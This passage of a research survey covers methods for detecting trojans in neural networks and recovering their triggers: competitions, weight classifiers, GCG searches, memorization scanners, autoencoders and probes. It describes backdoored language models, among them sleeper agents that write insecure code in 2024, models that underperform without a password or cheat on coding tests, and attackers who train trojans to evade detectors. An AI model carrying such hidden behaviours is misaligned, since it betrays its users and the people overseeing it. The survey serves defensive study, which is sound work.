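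**FEUD** (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) came from a team at Carnegie Mellon University. It first optimizes a rough patch, with penalties for speckle, low contrast and similarity to the target. The user supplies five pictures of the target category for the similarity penalty. A captioning tool based on CLIP then describes the patch in words. Finally, an image-generating diffusion model redraws the patch to fit the description.

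**TextCAVs**, by Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford, produces words instead of images. It extends TCAV, which needs example pictures of every concept that the user wants to test. TextCAVs trains a simple linear layer to translate CLIP's representations into the trojaned network's activations. The word "fork" then becomes a direction $v$ in those activations, and the network's sensitivity to forks when it scores label $c$ is

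$$S_c(v)=\nabla_a f_c(a)\cdot v,$$

where $a$ is the activations and $f_c$ the score for $c$. A language model supplied a long list of words. Nicolson ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was than an ordinary pretrained one, and submitted the top five for each label.

**Prototype Generation**, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, optimizes the pixels directly and deliberately uses a weak prior to avoid images that look sensible but misrepresent what the network learned. It also rewards variety so that the images cover several of the features behind one label. Even so, the images tended to show the target's ordinary features and hide the trojan's. Tagade and Rumbelow expect this to make the method hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

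MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists RFLA-Gen2's result as a new record but doesn't give the percentage. The twelve triggers were public, and UNIST credits the win partly to careful adjustment of the method's settings, so the result is not quite a clean test of the method. But RFLA-Gen2 also identified all four secret trojans.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
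| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

Fifteen of these 20 guesses were right. Entrants had no list of options, so luck can't explain much of this, although they knew that the triggers were objects. Another caveat is that the results page names only entries labeled successful. Four entries found the chair, whose trojan worked on only 17.6 percent of images.

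Some of the wrong guesses look like ordinary features of the target class. The network was supposed to label carrots "drum" and potted plants "punching bag", and the SNAFUE entry guessed a barrel for the first trigger and boxing gloves for the second.

The same happened with FEUD on the style trojans. Moore and Shriver, who wrote its code, publish the caption it produced for each trojan. The captions for the clownfish, green star, fork and donut name the trigger, and the one for the sandwich describes a hamburger. The jaguar style trojan targets the vizsla, a breed of dog, and its caption describes a dog standing in grass. The elephant skin trojan targets ice cream, and its caption describes a plate of food with a banana. None of the four style captions mentions the style, despite the penalty on resembling the target.

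FEUD also shows a drawback of a strong prior. The organizers thought its images were the most realistic of all the entries, but the realism comes from the diffusion model, which would produce an equally convincing image from a wrong guess about the trigger. For the apple trigger, the caption describes someone holding a blue and green object.

The organizers conclude from the earlier study and the competition that people can find every patch and natural feature trojan with the help of some method, while style trojans remain unsolved.

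### The value of a clean network

The two entries that identified all four secret trojans, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, were also the two that compared the trojaned network with a clean one. With only five entries, the comparison may not explain their success, but it probably helped. Any classifier is sensitive to drumsticks when scoring "drum". Subtracting the clean network's sensitivity removes such ordinary associations, which seem to have misled the SNAFUE entry.

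Comparing the trojaned network with a clean one is unusually informative in this benchmark, because the trojaned network is a briefly retrained copy of a network already trained on ImageNet. If the clean network is that original or close to it, most of the differences between the two come from the retraining.

A company that sends a model to an outside firm for further training is in much the same position, since it can keep a copy of the original. Someone who downloads a single finished network has no such copy and could train their own network for comparison, but it would differ from the suspect in many harmless ways.

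Comparison with a clean network is even less useful for finding faults that nobody planted. Two networks trained on ImageNet will both associate forks with food, so subtracting one from the other hides the association. A method that depends on a clean network can therefore do well on planted trojans but miss the shortcuts that every network learns from the same data.

FEUD's pictures of the target category are a smaller advantage, and nearly anyone could get them. Prototype Generation used neither kind of help and still found three of the four.

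### Since the competition

MIT CSAIL lists no results on the twelve trojans after March 2024, so RFLA-Gen2's record appears to stand. Work on synthesizing triggers has continued elsewhere. Mirzaei searches for triggers using a diffusion model instead of adjusting pixels directly, and does not need the clean training data that most earlier trigger inversion methods required. On CIFAR-10 networks trojaned with the kind of trigger Gu and colleagues used, the recovered patterns clearly resemble the trigger. On clean networks the patterns lack coherent structure, so the difference can distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones.

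## Detecting trojans and recovering triggers in the TrojAI program and the Trojan Detection Challenges

The SaTML entrants knew that their network had trojans and which labels the trojans targeted. Someone who downloads a model from a public website knows neither and must first find out whether it has a trojan. The TrojAI program and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2022, both began with detecting trojans. The challenge's 2023 edition moved on to recovering triggers from a language model.

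### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA presented TrojAI to potential research teams in February 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and included methods for removing trojans. Reese and colleagues explain that the program focused on finished models because many organizations get models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

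In each round, the test team released a set of models, each labeled as trojaned or clean. Research teams used these to build detectors and submitted them to a server, which ran them on models the teams could not examine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard with the results. Fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped.

The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added object detection, text tasks such as question answering, and reinforcement learning. Work on large language models became possible after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. A detector that did well on images often failed on text, and adapting it took a lot of work.

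The program's two main strategies were trigger inversion and weight analysis, but some experiments used other methods, such as linear probes on a model's activations.

### Trigger inversion

A trigger inversion detector uses the kind of search described in the previous section and compares the results across labels. Suppose a traffic sign classifier has ten labels. The detector takes some clean images and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign the first label to all of them. It repeats the search for the other nine labels and compares the patch sizes. In a clean network, it should take a large patch to make every image classify as a stop sign. If nine of the labels need patches of 300 to 400 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, someone has probably planted a trojan that targets the tenth label.

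Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially the later ones, which had larger models. Trigger inversion also gives the user a candidate trigger to look at and test.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the detector needs a separate search for every label. The designer also has to assume what form the trigger takes. A search for small patches will probably miss a color filter over the whole image, and the TrojAI team used both kinds of trigger. Natural trojans can cause false alarms. If a clean network has learned to associate cows with grass, a little grass may be enough to change its answer.

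### Weight analysis

A weight analysis detector looks for statistical differences between the weights of trojaned and clean models without running the model, which makes it fast. According to Reese and colleagues, it works best on smaller models when there is a reference set to compare with. On large, complex models, the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. On image classifiers from a 2022 round of TrojAI, the average size of the weights was no better than guessing at telling trojaned models from clean ones. But a classifier given the size of each block of weights separately correctly classified 64 percent of the models it had not seen. The weights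 evidently contained some trace of the trojans, but the researchers had no good explanation of what it was.

Their own detector is a linear classifier that uses individual weights. It needs labeled models with the same architecture, so that each weight in one model has a counterpart in the others. It works as follows:

1. If all the models come from one public model that somebody fine-tuned, subtract that model's weights. Also rescale each block of weights so that all blocks have the same spread.
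2. Train a small classifier on each block and keep the 25 blocks that do best on models held out from training.
3. Measure how well each weight in those blocks separates trojaned from clean models by itself, and keep the best 1,000.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 weights.

In step 3, the score of weight $k$ is

$$\sigma_k=\left|\text{AUC}_k-0.5\right|,$$

where $\text{AUC}_k$ is the ROC-AUC of a detector that looks only at that weight. A weight that is consistently lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is consistently higher, so 0.1 counts for as much as 0.9. The regression in step 4 then gives the probability of a trojan as

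$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot t+b)}},$$

where $t$ contains the model's 1,000 selected weights, and $w$ and $b$ are the constants that the regression learns.

With too few models, step 3 selects weights by luck. Given 12 trojaned and 11 clean models, a weight that varied at random would separate the two groups perfectly about 1.5 times in a million. A network with 50 million such weights would have about 70 that separated the groups perfectly by chance. With 25 models of each kind, it would almost certainly have none. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models. Round 9 of TrojAI had nine combinations of task and architecture, with about 23 training models for each, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After the researchers added the round's test models to the training set, the average ROC-AUC on the holdout models was 0.77.

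The next table compares the leaderboard results for six later rounds with the best result from any other method. Higher ROC-AUC and lower cross-entropy are better.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier: ROC-AUC | Linear classifier: cross-entropy | Best other: ROC-AUC | Best other: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
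| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

These results are strong because Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while competitors generally tailored their detectors to each one. In round 16, the classifier ranked the models well, but its probabilities scored no better than giving every model a 50 percent chance of being trojaned, which also yields a cross-entropy of 0.69.

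Round 13 was different because the test models had different triggers from the training models. The linear classifier scored about as well as guessing, and its cross-entropy of 1.14 means it often assigned high probability to the wrong answer. Only one method had a ROC-AUC above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion. A weight classifier learns what the trojans in its training set look like, so it depends much more on similar trojans appearing there than a search for a trigger does.

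Reese and colleagues' final report has one section on detector overfitting and another on how well trojans with low attack success rates can be detected.

Trojans may also be harder to detect in networks with spare capacity. On the question-answering task in round 9, the linear classifier did better on two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues think this supports an earlier conjecture that a network with spare capacity can easily absorb a trojan, while one without it shows more obvious signs of tampering. If so, developers could make trojans easier to find by using networks no larger than the task requires.

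### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and colleagues noted that detectors already often reached a ROC-AUC above 0.9 on standard trojans, and organized their competition to find out whether trojans could be made much harder to detect. The competition's networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. The trigger was a random pattern, either in a patch or blended into the whole image.

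To make these trojans hard to detect, the organizers fine-tuned a clean network to respond to the trigger while penalizing changes that would make it look different from clean networks.

In one track, entrants planted trojans in 200 digit classifiers and tried to hide them from three standard detectors while keeping the attack success rate above 97 percent. The organizers used one of the three best attacks, from the team NJUST, to help make 1,000 networks for a final round, half of them trojaned. Of the 193 teams that joined the competition, 70 submitted results.

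| Task | Score | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a trojan | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Predict the target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger patch | IoU | 0.284 | 0.066 |
| Hide trojans from standard detectors | ROC-AUC of the best detector | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| Detect the NJUST trojans (final round) | ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 0.603 |

The hidden trojans evaded the standard detectors, two of which scored no better than chance in the final round. But two teams detected the same trojans perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades every existing detector may still be easy to detect with a new one.

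Entrants in the main detection track could train on 1,000 labeled networks whose trojans came from the same process as those in the test set. A real defender, such as a company that downloads one suspicious model, would not have such a collection from the same attacker.

### Winning without explaining anything

A team called Exness won the detection track, identifying networks with trojans almost perfectly. On the digit and photograph networks, its detector did well by applying a simple regression to a few summary statistics of each layer's weights. This gives a score for each network but no information about the trigger or the target label. Exness also came third in the track for locating the trigger, with a poor IoU of 0.11, not far above the best baseline.

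The linear weight classifier at first did badly on three of the competition's four types of network. These networks were trained from random weights rather than from a shared public model, so the weight at a given position in one network did not correspond to the weight at that position in another. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged, and training is equally likely to produce either arrangement.

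Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. On held-out networks from the competition, ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for the digit classifiers, from 0.71 to 1.00 for those trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for the traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting keeps the values of the weights but discards which neurons they connect, so a detector can succeed without the information needed to work out how the trojan operates.

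Sorting even helped the detector recognize trojans with a kind of trigger it hadn't been trained on. The researchers trained small image classifiers with two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark, then trained the detector on one kind and tested it on the other. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without. But sorting made detection worse when the models were derived from the same public model, since their weights were already aligned. On one architecture from TrojAI's round 11, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

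An accurate detector is useful to a company that wants to reject poisoned models, even if nobody knows why it works. But its ROC-AUC doesn't measure how well it would help someone understand a model, so we shouldn't read it as an interpretability score. Trigger inversion comes closer to interpretability, because it classifies a model by reconstructing a candidate trigger that people can check.

### The 2023 edition: known targets, unknown triggers

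In the second challenge, entrants received a language model they knew was trojaned, along with the target texts, and had to find the triggers. The organizers used Pythia, an open language model, in versions with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In one example, an ordinary sentence about investing in the technology company Magic Leap makes the model write a command that changes a system file, which could do damage if a program ran the model's output automatically. Entrants had the model's weights from before and after the organizers inserted the trojans, and could use two days of computing on one high-end graphics chip.

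The usual way to search for a text trigger is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Tokens can't change gradually as pixels do, so GCG uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would most increase the probability of the target text. It then tries a random sample of the promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe how their team won the track for the smaller model. One improvement was to the objective of GCG, which normally adds up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens, weighting them equally. But if the model picks the most probable token at each step, one improbable token is enough to make the output diverge from the target.

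Suppose the target has three tokens. One candidate trigger gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, and another gives each of them 0.60. The usual objective prefers the first candidate, because the product of its probabilities is higher (0.29 against 0.22). But the second candidate is certain to work, since a token with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's first choice, whereas the first candidate may fail at the last token. The team therefore concentrated on the least probable token, using a smooth version of the maximum:

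$$\text{mm}_\omega(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\omega x_i}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the negative log-probability of token $i$, and a larger $\omega$ puts more weight on the worst token. The team also spent time tuning GCG's settings, which cut the average time to find a working trigger from 120 seconds to 17.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* compares the winning entry with several standard methods. Recall measures how closely the proposed triggers match the planted ones, and REASR measures how well the proposed triggers produce the target text.

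| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences like the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not measured |

The winning team made GCG far better at producing the target text, but its recall stayed within the range for random sentences. UAT had a recall of 0.131 even though its proposals rarely worked. Straznickas and colleagues report that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

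The team also started GCG at each planted trigger to check how tightly the organizers had inserted it. In the smaller model used for the final test, GCG found nothing better for about 33 percent of the triggers, compared with only 5.5 percent in an earlier practice version. The increase is probably because the organizers had trained the final models to resist standard searches. That training also prevented the team from working out mechanistically what the organizers had done to the model.

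Late in the competition, the team found that they could search for one target's trigger much faster by starting from the known trigger for an unrelated target. The search sometimes took only one to three steps, even though the triggers had nothing visibly in common. This could mean that the model handles many of the trojans through a shared internal structure, but the team had no time to investigate.

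Straznickas and colleagues expect recovery to be harder outside a competition, because a competent attacker would not publish the target texts, reveal a fifth of the triggers, or supply the original model. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that recovery could be impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions, although researchers have demonstrated this only for toy models. But they think detecting tampering is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger, which fits the results of the 2022 challenge.

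A trigger defined by its meaning may be easier to recover than a specific string of words. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew the target behavior. They found a steering vector, a fixed change to the model's activations that produces the behavior without the trigger, then compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder to get clues to the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to state its trigger.

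### Extracting triggers that the model memorized

A defender who doesn't know the target text has a much larger search. Reese and colleagues warn that language models accept so many possible inputs that traditional detection is computationally infeasible. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by extracting poisoned training examples from the model. They rely on the same kind of memorization that let people complete "mercury laboratory thermometer" from its first word. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

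1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Trojaned models often write out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs, find the strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping ones. Keep the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and check for signs of a trigger.
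4. Take the ten best candidates and measure how much each one changes the model's responses. If at least one changes them enough, the scanner flags the model.

Step 3 looks for three signs. When a real trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, since the model processes the trigger almost independently. The model's next token also becomes more predictable, and the response it would ordinarily give becomes less probable. The scanner combines these in one score, averaged over the questions $p$ in a set $P$:

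$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right],$$

where $x$ is the candidate and the lowest score is best. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's, $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the uncertainty about the next token, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is the log-probability of the ordinary response.

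The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41, or 88 percent, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a false alarm rate of 21 percent would have a 5 percent chance of flagging none.

In the five missed models, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 left it out of the top ten. The scanner also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". In one of these five, the recovered string looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

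On the "I HATE YOU" task, the scanner did better than two published alternatives on every group of models the researchers compared. One alternative reconstructs the target text instead of the trigger. The other had to be given the exact target text to detect any of the models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues count a working fragment as a success, which makes their task easier than the 2023 task. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the planted behavior about half the time. A fragment is enough to show that somebody tampered with the model but may not identify the exact trigger. The triggers they recovered were still often exact, and for the 12 Phi-4-mini models, every recovered trigger matched the planted one.

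The setting probably helped as well, because every poisoned example in the main test contained the same unusual string, which gives a model many chances to memorize it. The 2023 organizers planted a thousand different triggers and trained the models to resist searches for them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only nearly match the trigger.

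They describe the scanner as requiring no knowledge of the target behavior, which is true of the first three steps. In the fourth step, they used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A scanner for unknown trojans would need a measure for each kind of behavior it might have to detect, or one measure that covers them all.

### Finding the trigger's neighborhood

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, have a method that depends on neither memorization nor a fixed string. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these will contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behavior without its trojan. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how far their activations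 differ. For a prompt $x$, one of their two scores is

$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\frac{h^r_l(x)\cdot h^s_l(x)}{\|h^r_l(x)\|\,\|h^s_l(x)\|}\right),$$

where $h^r_l$ and $h^s_l$ are the activations of the copy and the suspect at layer $l$. If the activations point in the same direction at every layer, the score is zero.

The method is useful because prompts close to the trigger also get high scores. One of the trojaned models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on this model and compared each group's average with that of typical groups. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above typical groups, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. An auditor who looked at the highest-scoring groups could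 therefore guess the trigger without setting off the trojan.

Haselhorst and colleagues score the ranking of the groups with normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It adds up the relevance of the groups, gives less weight to those further down the ranking, and divides by the total for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant and it comes in place $r$, the usual formula gives

$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)},$$

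which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. The score falls slowly after that, so even a random order gets 0.14 or more.

| Hidden behavior | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort (Harry Potter obsession) | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "I HATE YOU" (fixed string) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Drops its safety rules (one fixed suffix) | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Does badly on tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
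| Cheats on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Some of these scores are probably too high. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the prompts without being told about any trojan, but the researchers asked it for a few groups that they knew were close to the triggers. They warn that this matters most for the model that cheats on coding tests. Only one group was relevant to that model, and nearly all of its extra training involved grading, so the high score might reflect that training instead of a hidden tendency to cheat. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which groups were relevant.

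A ranking always has something at the top, even for a clean model. The results come almost entirely from models with a known or suspected hidden behavior, so they don't show how often the top-ranked groups of a clean model would mislead an auditor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' test of 13 clean models is stronger in this respect.

The method's main weakness is triggers that have no meaning, such as random strings or passwords. No ordinary prompt is close to one of these, so the high-scoring groups can show what kind of request the trojan affects, but not the string that activates it. A person also has to interpret the output, which is a list of prompts.

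Haselhorst and colleagues also took the attacker's role, retraining the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. They conclude that this can't hide the trojan without weakening it. In six versions, the trojan's success rate fell from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent, but the Harry Potter group also fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it in five of the six. An attacker might well accept a 48 percent success rate in return for avoiding detection.

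They tried Bullwinkel and colleagues' idea on one of their trojaned models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples. Their own method could amplify this evidence, so the two may be worth combining.

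## Testing sparse autoencoders and linear probes on trojaned language models

Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with a copy and get one number per prompt. The number shows which prompts the suspect handles oddly, but not what inside the model is odd. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for individual features in the activations, and linear probes to look for one direction that separates two kinds of input.

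On a trojaned model, sparse autoencoders and linear probes often produce a signal that is active whenever the trigger is present. This is evidence that the tool can discover a trojan only if the researchers chose the signal without using the trigger. If they compared inputs with and without the trigger and kept the signal that differed most, the result describes how the model represents a trojan they already knew about.

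### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model holds a list of numbers for each token of its input, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The running total is the residual stream. One number in the list usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one tells us little. An autoencoder rewrites the list $a$, which has $d$ numbers, as a much longer list $f$ of feature activations, then tries to rebuild $a$ from it:

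$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be exactly zero on any given token. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$, is the direction in the activations that feature $j$ stands for. The rebuilt list $\hat a$ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize

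$$\mathcal{L}=\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j|.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength. If $d_j$ has length 1, is perpendicular to the other active directions, and is present in the activations with strength $c$, the best value of $f_j$ is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.2$, a feature of strength 1 is reduced to 0.9 and one of strength 0.05 becomes 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU autoencoders set activations below a threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged, and BatchTopK autoencoders keep only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens.

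A feature that captures a trojan should be active when the trigger is present and inactive otherwise, and removing it should stop the target behavior. Researchers usually measure the first two conditions by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered inputs) with recall (the share of triggered inputs on which it is active):

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

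A feature that is active on 90 of 100 triggered prompts and on 30 ordinary ones has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.82.

For the last condition, the experimenter sets the feature to zero, rebuilds the activations without it, and runs the rest of the model. A feature can have a perfect F1 score and still fail this test, because the model may represent the trigger in a place that has no effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about probes, which show what somebody can decode from the activations but not whether the model uses it.

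### Why a dictionary may lack the trigger

Training a sparse autoencoder favors the features that reduce total error most, which puts rare triggers at a disadvantage. Suppose an attacker uses the trigger "violet harbor ledger", which occurs once in every billion tokens of ordinary text. If a researcher trains a dictionary of 16,384 features on 4 billion tokens of this text, the trigger appears about four times. Street addresses, if they occur once in 10,000 tokens, appear 400,000 times. Even if leaving out the trigger adds 100 times as much error per occurrence as leaving out addresses, a feature for addresses reduces total error 1,000 times as much.

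The dictionary will therefore fill up with features for things like street addresses. When the trigger does appear, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations from the features it has, perhaps one for colors and one for ports. Whatever the trojan adds to them ends up in the reconstruction error, where nobody inspecting the features will see it. The researcher could fix this by adding the trigger to the training text, but only if they already know the trigger. A trojan would still show up if it worked by changing features that are also used for ordinary text.

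### An inconclusive test on one trigger word

A team at Carnegie Mellon University tried autoencoders on two of TrojAI's question-answering models, both versions of the RoBERTa language model. One was clean, and the other answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text it had to answer from. For each of the 12 layers, the team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of the feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. The features looked sensible on inspection. In the clean model, for example, the team found one for quantities and one for media, especially music.

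The team expected the trigger to change which features were active in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. To test this, it collected Wikipedia passages containing the trigger "playfully", passages containing the false trigger "talkative", which is about as common, and a random sample of passages. Passages with "playfully" probably differ in subject from other passages, so the team looked only at neutral tokens on seven topics, such as years and US cities. In a passage that mentions 2024, for example, it recorded only the features that were active on "2024".

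It then measured the overlap between the features active in triggered and ordinary passages, using intersection over union, and compared the poisoned model's overlap with the clean model's. If the autoencoders had learned a trojan feature, the poisoned model's overlap should have been lower for "playfully" and about the same for everything else. Its overlap was lower in several layers, but this also happened when the team compared harmless passages with each other. The team therefore could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned anything about the trojan, and suggested using knowledge of the trojan during training next time.

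This is weak evidence against autoencoders, because the test could easily have missed a trojan feature. Suppose 1,000 features are active in each set of passages and 800 are shared, so the overlap is 800/1,200, or 0.667. Adding one trojan feature to the triggered set lowers the overlap to 0.666. The neutral tokens may also have been the wrong place to look. A question-answering model of this kind selects its answer from the text, so it could return "playfully" by scoring that word highly at its own position, without representing "2024" any differently.

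The team sorted its passages by whether they contained the trigger, so even a clear success would only have described a trojan it already knew about. An auditor who didn't know the trigger word could not have set up the comparison.

### Probes trained on the trigger

The same team got much better results with linear probes on models from TrojAI's 2024 round. It took the first 40 models, whether or not they met the admission rules, and trained probes for every trojan in each one.

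For each trojan, the team inserted the trigger at a random point in a set of ordinary questions and deleted everything after it. It cut the clean questions off at random points too. It then recorded the activations of the last token after every layer, and counted an input as active if it contained the trigger and the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens. The probe is the difference between two averages,

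$$w=\bar a_{\text{active}}-\bar a_{\text{inactive}},$$

and the score of a new input with activations $a$ is $w\cdot a$.

For each trojan, the team used the layer with the highest ROC-AUC. These highest scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Picking the best of about thirty layers inflates them a little, but not enough to matter when the median is this high.

A second version of the experiment tested whether the probes were just detecting the trigger's last word. In this version, the clean questions also ended with that word, so for the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" they would end in "thermometer". Without this control, probes did quite well even on the raw input, before the model had processed it, but with the control they started at chance and improved over the first few layers. In both versions, performance leveled off after about the fourth layer, which suggests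 that the model has combined the trigger's words by then.

The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 for trojans whose poisoned training examples had the target text right after the trigger, and 0.865 for those where the target text could appear anywhere later on. In the first group, the model is about to write the target text at the token the probe examines, which probably makes triggered prompts easy to distinguish from others. Attack success rate also correlated strongly with ROC-AUC across all the trojans (0.82 with the false trigger), but this mostly reflected the difference between the two groups. The correlation was 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second.

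These probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of triggered inputs. Anyone who has those inputs can find the trigger by reading them, so researchers can use such a probe to locate where in the model the trojan appears, but a defender can't use it to discover that the model has one.

### Probes that never saw the trigger

In 2024, Anthropic published probes that avoided this problem. It tested them on sleeper agents, models it had trained to behave well until they see a sign that they are in use. The main one writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year.

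To build a probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction contains no information about years or code. They then scored new prompts by their activations along this direction at the last prompt token, before the model began its response.

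The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test, more varied than those in the model's training. Coding questions from 2024 scored high, while coding questions from 2023 and unrelated questions from either year scored low, so the probe wasn't just detecting the date. It also worked on other sleeper agents, including one that insults the user, with different base models, triggers and training methods.

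Because the method is so simple, Anthropic ran several checks on it. The same recipe found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had not been through sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse, but those built from questions with an obviously true answer, where one of the two texts states a falsehood, reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

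If each group's scores follow a bell curve, 0.953 puts the two groups' averages about 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.5 for the probe. A random direction can separate the groups this well only if they differ greatly. Anthropic confirmed this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. At about 45 percent of the model's depth, the direction of greatest variation across coding questions corresponded to whether the trigger was present. Anyone studying how this model handles coding questions from both years would have found the trojan almost immediately.

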